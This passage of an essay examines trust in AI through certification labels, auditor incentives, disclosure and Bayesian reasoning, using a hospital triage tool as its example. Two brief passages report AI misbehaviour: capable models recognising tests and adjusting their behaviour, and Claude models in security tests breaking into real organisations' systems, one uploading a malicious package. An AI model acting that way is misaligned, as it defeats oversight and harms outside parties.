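| The same 232 | MyJob, label with requirements | 2.63 | 1.97 |
| 846, mostly in Britain | MyJob, label with requirements | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| The same 846 | Music system, label with requirements | 0.77 | 0.99 |

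Every label raised trust, but by very different amounts. The longer label increased trust in MyJob's competence by 2.63 points in the second experiment and by 0.81 in the third. The first two experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, so the British figures from the third are probably a better guide to the general public. The difference between high and low stakes was not significant.

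The last column suggests that people infer too much from the label. It includes responses to statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no panel of experts could certify about software.

Seeing a certified system also made people trust uncertified systems less and feel less inclined to use them. Participants in the third experiment read that the uncertified systems had "not received a certification label". Shoppers are rarely told this and may not notice that a label is missing.

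Labels can also show degrees of trustworthiness. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and the price people would pay all rose with the level on the label. Short advertising slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. People who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between green and red.

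Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabeled products about the same as products with a yellow label. A middling guess is sensible for someone who knows only that some products are good and some are bad, though Pfeuffer calls it a bias. The result also does not contradict the loss of trust in uncertified systems that de Almeida and colleagues found. Their label had only one level, so uncertified systems ranked lowest, whereas Pfeuffer's participants could see that a red label was worse than none.

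*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust was higher only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

### Why the results differ

The exception in *In Seal We Trust?* fits Möllering's point that an institution can be a basis for trust only for people who trust the institution itself. A simpler explanation may be that people who trust institutions are more trusting in general and would have rated the AI higher even without a seal.

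A label's effect on trust probably also depends on how well people understand it. De Almeida and Pfeuffer both explained their labels before asking about trust. In the British experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system against criteria proposed by the Commission's expert group. An unexplained label may have no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, cites a 2008 experiment in which labels did not affect trust, possibly because participants did not understand or recognise them.

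It also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label doesn't increase trust further. This could help explain the large effects on MyJob, since people tend to distrust AI in recruitment, which leaves a lot of room for a label to raise their trust.

Participants in these experiments knew little about the products apart from the label. Pfeuffer's participants also had a picture, an invented brand name and sometimes a slogan. A seal on the login screen would probably affect the nurse much less, because she has used her triage tool hundreds of times. A label can also change people's opinion of an AI without significantly changing how much the AI influences them, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warnings about sycophancy.

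### When is a label informative?

None of the label experiments so far can show whether trust became more accurate. Pfeuffer randomly assigned traffic-light labels to products that did not exist, so a fridge with a green label was no better than one with a red label. She did this to isolate the effect of the label, and the experiment shows that people will follow a label that carries no information.

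A label is informative if good systems are more likely to have it than bad ones. Let s be the share of tools on the market that are good, g the share of good tools with the label, and b the share of bad tools with the label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a labelled tool is good is

s × g ÷ [s × g + (1 − s) × b].

Suppose that 60 of 100 triage tools are good. The table shows what a buyer should conclude in three cases.

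| Good tools with the label | Bad tools with the label | Chance that a labelled tool is good | Chance that an unlabelled tool is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 2% | 88% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the buyer should trust labelled tools more and unlabelled ones much less. In the second, a labelled tool is very likely to be good, but the lack of a label barely lowers a tool's chance of being good, because few providers have applied for one. The third label is worthless, and any trust it adds is a mistake.

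Whether people are right to trust uncertified systems less therefore depends on how common certification is. The lack of a certificate is a bad sign if most good tools have one. But if certification is new, voluntary and expensive, the hospital could reject a good tool because its provider has not applied yet.

In theory, voluntary labels should spread until almost every product has one. If honest disclosure costs nothing, sellers with the best products disclose first. Buyers then suspect the rest, so the next best sellers disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process often stops partway, because sellers can publish their favourable results and withhold the others. Compulsory labels have sometimes worked better. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers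 moved to the cleaner ones. Public report cards on health care also influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid patients who might worsen their results.

### When a certified system performs badly

People who use a certified system can compare the certificate with their own experience. In *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues varied whether an AI system was certified and how reliable it was. According to RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where some of them work, certification raised users' expectations beyond what it could guarantee.

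Before using the AI, the study's 644 participants reportedly trusted it more if it was certified, and they were less ready to check its outputs. After use, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. When the AI performed badly, it violated people's expectations more if it was certified.

The loss of vigilance could do more harm than the extra trust. In the earlier example of minor injuries, a five-minute check was worthwhile if the tool was right less than 97.5% of the time. Suppose a nurse thinks a tool is right 95% of the time, and a certificate raises her estimate to 98%, so she stops checking. If the certificate covered only the provider's management and the tool is still right 95% of the time, she will lose an average of 10 minutes per patient to errors instead of spending 5 on a check.

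She will also be slower to discover her mistake. She could expect to find five errors if she checked 100 suggestions thoroughly, but only one if the certificate persuades her to check just 20.

Users' reliance on their own experience suggests that a certificate influences them most early on and cannot sustain their trust in a bad tool indefinitely. But assurance matters most for patients and the managers who buy the tool, who do not use it themselves and so cannot correct their trust through experience.

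The disappointment is harder to judge. Somebody who expected 98% accuracy because of a certificate and sees three errors in ten cases should lower their estimate by more than somebody who expected 80%. If both saw the same ten cases, the first person should normally still end up with the higher estimate, because the certificate was some evidence of accuracy. They would have good reason to end up lower only if the errors also cast doubt on the certifier or on the provider's honesty. A certificate that overstates a system's accuracy is therefore a risk for the provider, since it may attract customers who then feel cheated.

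### A market for lemons

A buyer choosing among many tools has a harder problem, because a bad tool can look as good as the others. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the consequences using the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. If buyers can't tell lemons from good cars, they will pay only the value of an average car. That may be too little for the owners of good cars, who then withdraw them. The average car gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

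The same thing could happen to careful AI providers. Suppose a good tool is worth €27,000 to a hospital and costs €18,000 to provide, while a bad one is worth €4,500. If 30% of tools are bad, hospitals that cannot tell them apart will pay up to €20,250, and careful providers can stay in business. If 60% are bad, hospitals will pay only up to €13,500, and careful providers will leave.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose in such a market. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. They earned 30 coins for every correct decision and learned immediately whether it was correct. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. (One passage of the paper has lemons *wrong* 15% of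 the time, but the payoffs show that this is a slip.)

Three, six or nine of the ten AIs were lemons, depending on the group, and participants did not know how many. The researchers replaced the AIs after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it. Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw an accuracy score of around 65% or 90% from an outside test. All the good AIs had the high score, so a low score always meant a lemon. A third of the lemons also had the high score but failed in use because of poor training data, so a high score left some doubt.

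The best result a participant could get depended on the market and the information, and it can be calculated from the accuracy of the two kinds of AI.

| Lemons among the ten AIs | Chance of a right answer from a random AI | From a random AI with a high accuracy score | From an AI known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| Six | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

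Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time. Under that assumption, people should delegate when there are three lemons, even without scores. With six, they should delegate only if they can see the scores. With nine, they should decide for themselves even if the score is high.

Participants who saw only names adapted to the market, but far too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly, although they had feedback on every decision. The AIs changed each time, which made learning harder, as it would for somebody who buys a different product every year.

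Accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated. Averaged over the groups with and without scores, people delegated 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. But the scores helped them choose a better AI when they delegated. In every ten decisions, people who saw scores got about 1.2 more right with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3, which could have been chance.

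Erlei and colleagues conclude that people became worse at using the scores as lemons became more common. In the market with nine lemons, they report that the share of delegated decisions that went to lemons was 55 percentage points above the ideal. That gap is too large to be right, because three of the four AIs with high scores in that market were lemons, so even somebody who used the scores perfectly would have picked a lemon 75% of the time. Limitations of the scores probably explain much of the decline.

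Another 30 people could delegate decisions to one good AI or any of nine lemons, but they saw each AI's data quality as well as its accuracy, which identified the good AI with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, and got about three more decisions right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good AI was right 90% of the time. On average, this cost them 147 coins, the value of about five correct decisions out of 30.

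Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It tested full information only in the market with nine lemons, and when many of the AIs are bad, people may be wary even of one they know is good. The group was also small.

The lemons were also unrealistically bad. On a yes-or-no question, a buyer who knew that an AI was right 15% of the time could do the opposite of what it said and be right 85% of the time. A poor AI on the real market is more likely to be only a little worse than its rivals, so avoiding it would help less. The researchers also fixed the prices and gave the sellers no choices to make, so the experiment is evidence about how buyers use information, not about whether good providers would leave the market.

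Information about quality also helped when people had no choice of AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to detect lies in transcripts from a game show. When people had a poor AI adviser and did not know its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was.

In both experiments, the information that helped was about how often the AI was right, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out.

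### Who should certify, and what should they check?

*In Seal We Trust?* found that participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the AI system, but understood these seals least. People may therefore ask for verification without knowing what it would involve.

Companies gain little trust by certifying themselves. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that self-certification and codes of conduct had a negligible effect on how trustworthy AI seemed, while the criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, many participants liked the idea of a central issuer, one of them so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Opinions on self-certification were mixed.

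These preferences are reasonable, but people can act on them only if they know who did the checking. A job applicant who thinks the CE mark on a hiring tool means an outside body approved it, when it is the provider's own declaration, may trust the tool more than they would if they knew.

Kahdan and colleagues also found that preferences depend on risk. For high-risk uses, people found a certificate for the AI application more convincing than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, management certificates seemed to work best. Patients who knew that the hospital's certificate covered only the provider's management would probably, and reasonably, find it unconvincing.

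People may disagree about how often to repeat the checks. Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay users for *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (2026), another study that RC Trust describes. Both groups reportedly preferred independent certifiers, and the lay users viewed certification more favourably. The experts wanted monitoring tied to updates, while the lay users preferred annual checks. If the triage tool had its annual check the week before Monday's update, it might be almost a year before anyone outside the company examined the new version.

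## When does institutional assurance deserve no trust?

A certificate is worthless as evidence if a bad product can get one as easily as a good one. Other industries have had auditors and certifiers for much longer than AI has, and researchers, courts and public inquiries have worked out why some of them failed. The same few causes recur, and the manager who bought the triage tool could check for most of them before relying on its certificate.

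### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it, since the company may not rehire the auditor after a harsh report. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But plants paid about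 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
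- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

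The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings within the legal limits, but the colleges found only 56% within them. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

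The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment.

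Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They have weaker, non-randomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe an auditor who was well paid but never rechecked, and an auditor whom plants could still choose would profit from a reputation for leniency.

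Rechecking only a fifth of the readings could be enough because an auditor's risk of exposure grows with each fake report. If each fake report has a 20% chance of a recheck that would expose it, an auditor who fakes k reports has a 1 − 0.8^k chance of being exposed. That is 20% for one fake report, 67% for five and 96% for fifteen, the most that one team could file in a year.

### When the weakest applicants want the seal most

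Even an honest certifier can end up with bad clients, because a company with something to hide may gain the most from a seal. Economists call this adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for it among websites displaying TRUSTe or BBBOnLine seals, which were meant to reassure visitors about privacy.

He compared about half a million of the most popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware.

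| Websites | Number | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

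TRUSTe's seal for websites was easy to get because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. The companies it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. One certified site belonged to a maker of advertising software known for installing itself without consent. Testers who gave another certified site an email address received 485 messages a week.

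TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. He made this comparison because certified sites might look worse just because they are more complex and so have more ways to fail a test. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, not spyware or the volume of email, so part of the result reflects the gap between what the seal covered and what visitors took it to mean. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

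TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements may be true without contradicting Edelman, because a rejection rate does not show whether the rejected applicants were the untrustworthy ones, and a site can rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail.

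BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman credits this for its better record. The evidence for that better record is weak, because only three of its certified sites were untrustworthy and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among complex sites, the estimate was that certified sites were less trustworthy than others. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

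TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate, but it fits his explanation that respectable founding members gave the seal a good name, which later applicants used. TRUSTe also neglected to recheck its members. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged it with skipping more than 1,000 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

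### When the regulator delegates checks to the maker

The Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in 2017, had a flaw that a certifier with all the facts would probably have caught. The FAA had for years let Boeing employees do many certification checks on its behalf. There are good reasons for such an arrangement, since a maker's engineers know the product best and a regulator rarely has enough staff to repeat their work. But these employees were assessing their own employer's aircraft, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it whatever mattered.

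The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that the software could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry concluded in 2020 that the FAA's delegation of safety work to Boeing had created conflicts of interest and weakened the agency's oversight. Boeing admitted mistakes and redesigned the software to compare two sensors.

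The original analysis may have been sound for the software as Boeing first designed it, but it no longer applied to the aircraft that airlines were flying. An update to a triage tool can make its validation study out of date in the same way.

### When the certificate covers the wrong thing

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and design documents, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

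TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's founder later admitted ordering staff to hide the evidence. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed with it about the rules. Those in force at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records unless they had evidence of a problem. French appeal courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

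The certificate might have been accurate about everything it covered, but patients needed to know what was inside the implant. A certificate for an AI provider's management system leaves a similar gap.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

In all the main AI schemes with an outside assessor, the company being assessed pays the assessor and usually chooses it too. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but a lenient auditor can still expect to be hired again. The pressure to be lenient could be worse than it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat because there are so few frontier AI developers. An auditor with three such clients might lose a third of its income by offending one.

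Delegation is also common. EU law lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves, and frontier developers write the safety frameworks that auditors in Illinois will use to judge them. Nobody seems to have compared certified and uncertified AI products as Edelman compared websites, so it is not known whether AI certificates suffer from adverse selection. The work required by ISO/IEC 42001 may deter careless companies, but not those with good paperwork and a poor model.

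AI products also change much faster than aircraft or implants. If a provider updates its tool monthly and auditors visit once a year, the auditors see at most one of every twelve versions while it is current.

Limited access also makes AI systems hard to check independently. In Gujarat, a second inspector could sample the same chimney a few days after the first. Outsiders can question the public version of a chatbot, but they need the company's cooperation to examine its training records or the models it uses only internally. Capable models are also increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own.

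### What counts as evidence of integrity?

An assessor with limited access depends on the company's honesty, as the PIP case shows. Outsiders can't observe that honesty directly, but they can look at whether the company kept its earlier promises.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to the Tech Trenches commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with goals that it will publish and grade itself against. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors pressed ahead.

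*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The statement refers only to weakened safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, made the more specific charge about the pause commitment in its announcement, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

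Anthropic's published response addresses its safety critics in general. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe, and that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

The number of signatures adds little to the case, since the signatories may all be relying on the same few documents. Some of them founded or run other AI companies. But they include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so a shared ideology is unlikely to explain why they signed. The documents are better evidence, and they support the part of the charge that says Anthropic weakened its policy. The statement says it did so "quietly", which is a poor description of a published policy that a senior executive explained to a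 magazine. The word may refer to other changes, though.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that openly giving up a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not restore the protection, because nobody can hold a company to a pause it no longer promises. The episode also weakens any company's voluntary promises as assurance, since Anthropic dropped this one when competition made it harder to keep, and its rivals face competition too.

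Other companies have also reversed themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually moved away from those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies whose customers can adapt a model and add their own safety controls. The news rarely covers kept promises, so a record based on headlines will look worse than the full one.

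### How to read a company's disclosures

A company that reports its own failures gives outsiders evidence of the failures and of its honesty. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

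Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration error. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Its admission of misalignment is more credible than praise would be, because it could drive customers away. But Anthropic investigated itself, and the four cases do not include a separate one that British government testers reported.

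The number of failures a company discloses is a poor basis for ranking it against others. Suppose one provider of triage tools has 10 serious faults in a year and reports 8, while another has 30 and reports 2. The second looks safer if we count only reports. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly point out that disclosure puts a company at a disadvantage, since documenting its weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids both risks.

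To better measure what share of a tool's faults the provider reports, the manager needs a second source, such as faults that hospitals find independently. If hospitals find 10 faults and the provider had already reported 8 of them, it probably reports about 80% of the tool's faults. If it had reported only one, the manager should assume there are many she has not heard about. The estimate is too high if hospitals and the provider tend to find the same obvious faults.

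### What departing staff can show

Staff can see much that auditors can't, so complaints from staff who are free to speak are useful evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October 2026. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the company's "culture is broken". In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and reports that he thinks the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

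OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, since practices can improve and still fall behind the risks. Robinson's criticism matters for assurance because outsiders relied on the reports he worked on. But in the passages quoted in the press, he writes about the company's pace and culture and does not allege that those reports were false.

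A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Researchers who give up jobs like these have a reason to be sure of their case. But they are a small and unrepresentative group, because Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and those content to stay seldom make public statements about it.

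The absence of complaints is reassuring only if employees can complain safely. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic used hidden non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after OpenAI was criticized for similar ones. An Anthropic co-founder publicly described the agreements as ambiguous, which the critic disputes. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and *Bot Mutiny* notes that no link to Robinson's departure has been reported. An outsider can't tell whether such a dismissal protects secrets or punishes dissent. Whistleblower protection laws, such as California's, help by giving staff somewhere to take a concern without resigning.

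These disputes all concern how companies manage severe risks from advanced AI, so they are weak evidence about whether a chatbot gives good advice on chest pain.

### Which remedies work?

The Gujarat experiment is by far the strongest evidence that changing an assurance scheme can make it more honest. The table lists the experiment's main changes and two other remedies, with their closest parallels in AI.

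| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Use in AI schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns and pays the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | None of the main schemes for paid audits or certificates |
| An independent body rechecks a random sample of audits | Part of the Gujarat package | Partly, for AI that counts as a medical device in the EU |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Part of the Gujarat package, with some separate evidence | None of the main schemes |
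| Unannounced visits | The PIP case shows the need, but no trial has tested them alone | EU medical devices |
| Stricter entry requirements | BBBOnLine's better record, which is weak evidence | ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers |

Under EU medical-device law, national authorities must review a sample of the notified bodies' assessments. The authorities review documents, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. A second laboratory could do the equivalent for the triage tool by testing the version now on sale on patient records that the provider has never seen.

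Governments can also avoid the conflict of interest by doing the assessment themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, but the law does not make this routine for every model. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it depends on developers for access before release.

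Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Gujarat rules raised the price of an audit by about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420 at the exchange rate Duflo and colleagues use). AI audits cost far more, but collecting the same fees from the same companies through a central fund would add little to that cost.

Frontier developers would need a higher rate of rechecking, because there are so few of them. If there were six companies and each yearly audit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 26% chance each year that none of them was. A regulator could recheck all six.

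## How should personal experience and institutional assurance be combined?

The manager has a certificate for the triage tool, and the nurse has her own record of using it. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a labelled tool is good, can also combine these two kinds of evidence.

Suppose half of all triage tools are good and err in 1% of cases, while the other half are bad and err in 10%. A certifier passes 90% of the good tools and 30% of the bad ones. The nurse uses a tool on twenty patients, checks every suggestion thoroughly and finds no errors.

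The calculation is easiest in odds. Before any evidence, the odds that the tool is good are 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the tool is good than if it is bad. For the certificate, the multiplier is 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3. For twenty uses without an error, it is 0.99^20 ÷ 0.90^20, or about 6.7. Together they raise the odds to about 20 to 1.

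| Evidence | Chance that the tool is good | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5% |
| The certificate | 75% | 3.3% |
| Twenty checked uses without an error | 87% | 2.2% |
| Both | 95% | 1.4% |

In the earlier example of minor injuries, checking was worthwhile if the tool was wrong in more than 2.5% of cases. A nurse with only the certificate should therefore keep checking, while one who has used the tool twenty times without an error could stop, even without a certificate. For patients with chest pain, a 5% chance of having a bad tool is still far too high.

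Experience can also outweigh a certificate. If the nurse had found two errors in her twenty uses, the chance that the certified tool was good would fall from 75% to 14%. The certifier could still be honest, because it passes three of every ten bad tools.

### When one kind of evidence adds nothing

Now suppose that a "bad" tool is one whose provider sells patients' data, and that the certifier passes good and bad tools at the same rates as before. The certificate again raises the chance that the tool is good to 75%. But using the tool cannot reveal whether its provider sells data, so twenty clean uses have a multiplier of 1. The nurse's estimate stays at 75% however long she uses the tool.

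The certificate may be useless for judging a local fault, such as the system misreading her colleagues' abbreviations. If the certifier never tested for that fault, she has only her own experience to go on.

A certifier that passes 90% of good tools and 90% of bad ones also has a multiplier of 1, and one that depends on its clients' fees may move towards passing both at similar rates. As with TRUSTe, its overall pass rate would not show whether it distinguishes good tools from bad ones, and the manager would learn more from how certified tools performed afterwards.

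Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the certificate and the nurse's record are related only through the tool's quality. If the certifier tested the tool only on adults and the nurse has used it only on adults, their evidence partly overlaps and reveals little about how the tool works on infants. The calculation also assumes that she notices the tool's errors. If she caught only 44% of them, like the reviewers of teaching videos, the multiplier for her clean record would fall from 6.7 to about 2.3, and the combined figure would fall from 95% to 87%.

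Real tools are not all clearly good or bad, and a hospital will rarely know how often a certifier passes bad ones. The percentages are therefore less useful than the questions they are based on, especially how much more likely the evidence would be if the tool were good than if it were bad.

### Trusting a tool to do what?

A tool can rank adults well, rank infants badly and protect everybody's data, so the hospital needs to judge each of these separately. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust in an AI is always trust that it will keep to some contract, and that people discussing it should state the contract. They use "contract" for any expected behaviour, whether or not it appears in a legal document. One contract could be "misses no more than one heart attack in a hundred", and another could be "works equally well for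 Black and white patients".

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that believing a contract will hold does not make trust appropriate, because the belief may have nothing to do with how the AI behaves. Jacovi and colleagues address this by calling trust warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. In principle, researchers could test for this by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. A nurse who trusts the tool because its screen looks polished would still trust it after a bad update, so her trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. Trust based on a certifier that passes 90% of everything is also unwarranted.

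Jacovi and colleagues compare trusting an AI to trusting a doctor, who may have a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from an institution with rigorous exams. The nurse's evidence is like the doctor's history, and the manager's is like the degree. They also describe how non-experts can rely on an expert's opinion of an AI, which is the patient's only option. But they leave trust in the developer for future work, and a hospital has to consider the developer when it cannot observe what happens to its data.

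*Trust in AI* (2022) quantifies contractual trust as a person's estimate of how likely a model is to meet a given contract, based on evidence about its behaviour. The 95% in the first example is such an estimate. The paper recommends weighing these estimates against the possible consequences when deciding how much a human should be involved.

### What the nurse, the patient and the manager can check

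| Person | Can check | Must take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Whether a suggestion fits the patient in front of her, and how the tool copes with local patients and abbreviations | Error rates in rare cases, what an update changed, what happens to the data |
| Patient | Whether the hospital recorded his symptoms and history correctly, and whether he is getting worse | Whether the tool works |
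| Manager | The certificate's scope and date, results for each group of patients, a trial on past cases, the contract | How the provider trained the model, and how thorough the auditors were |

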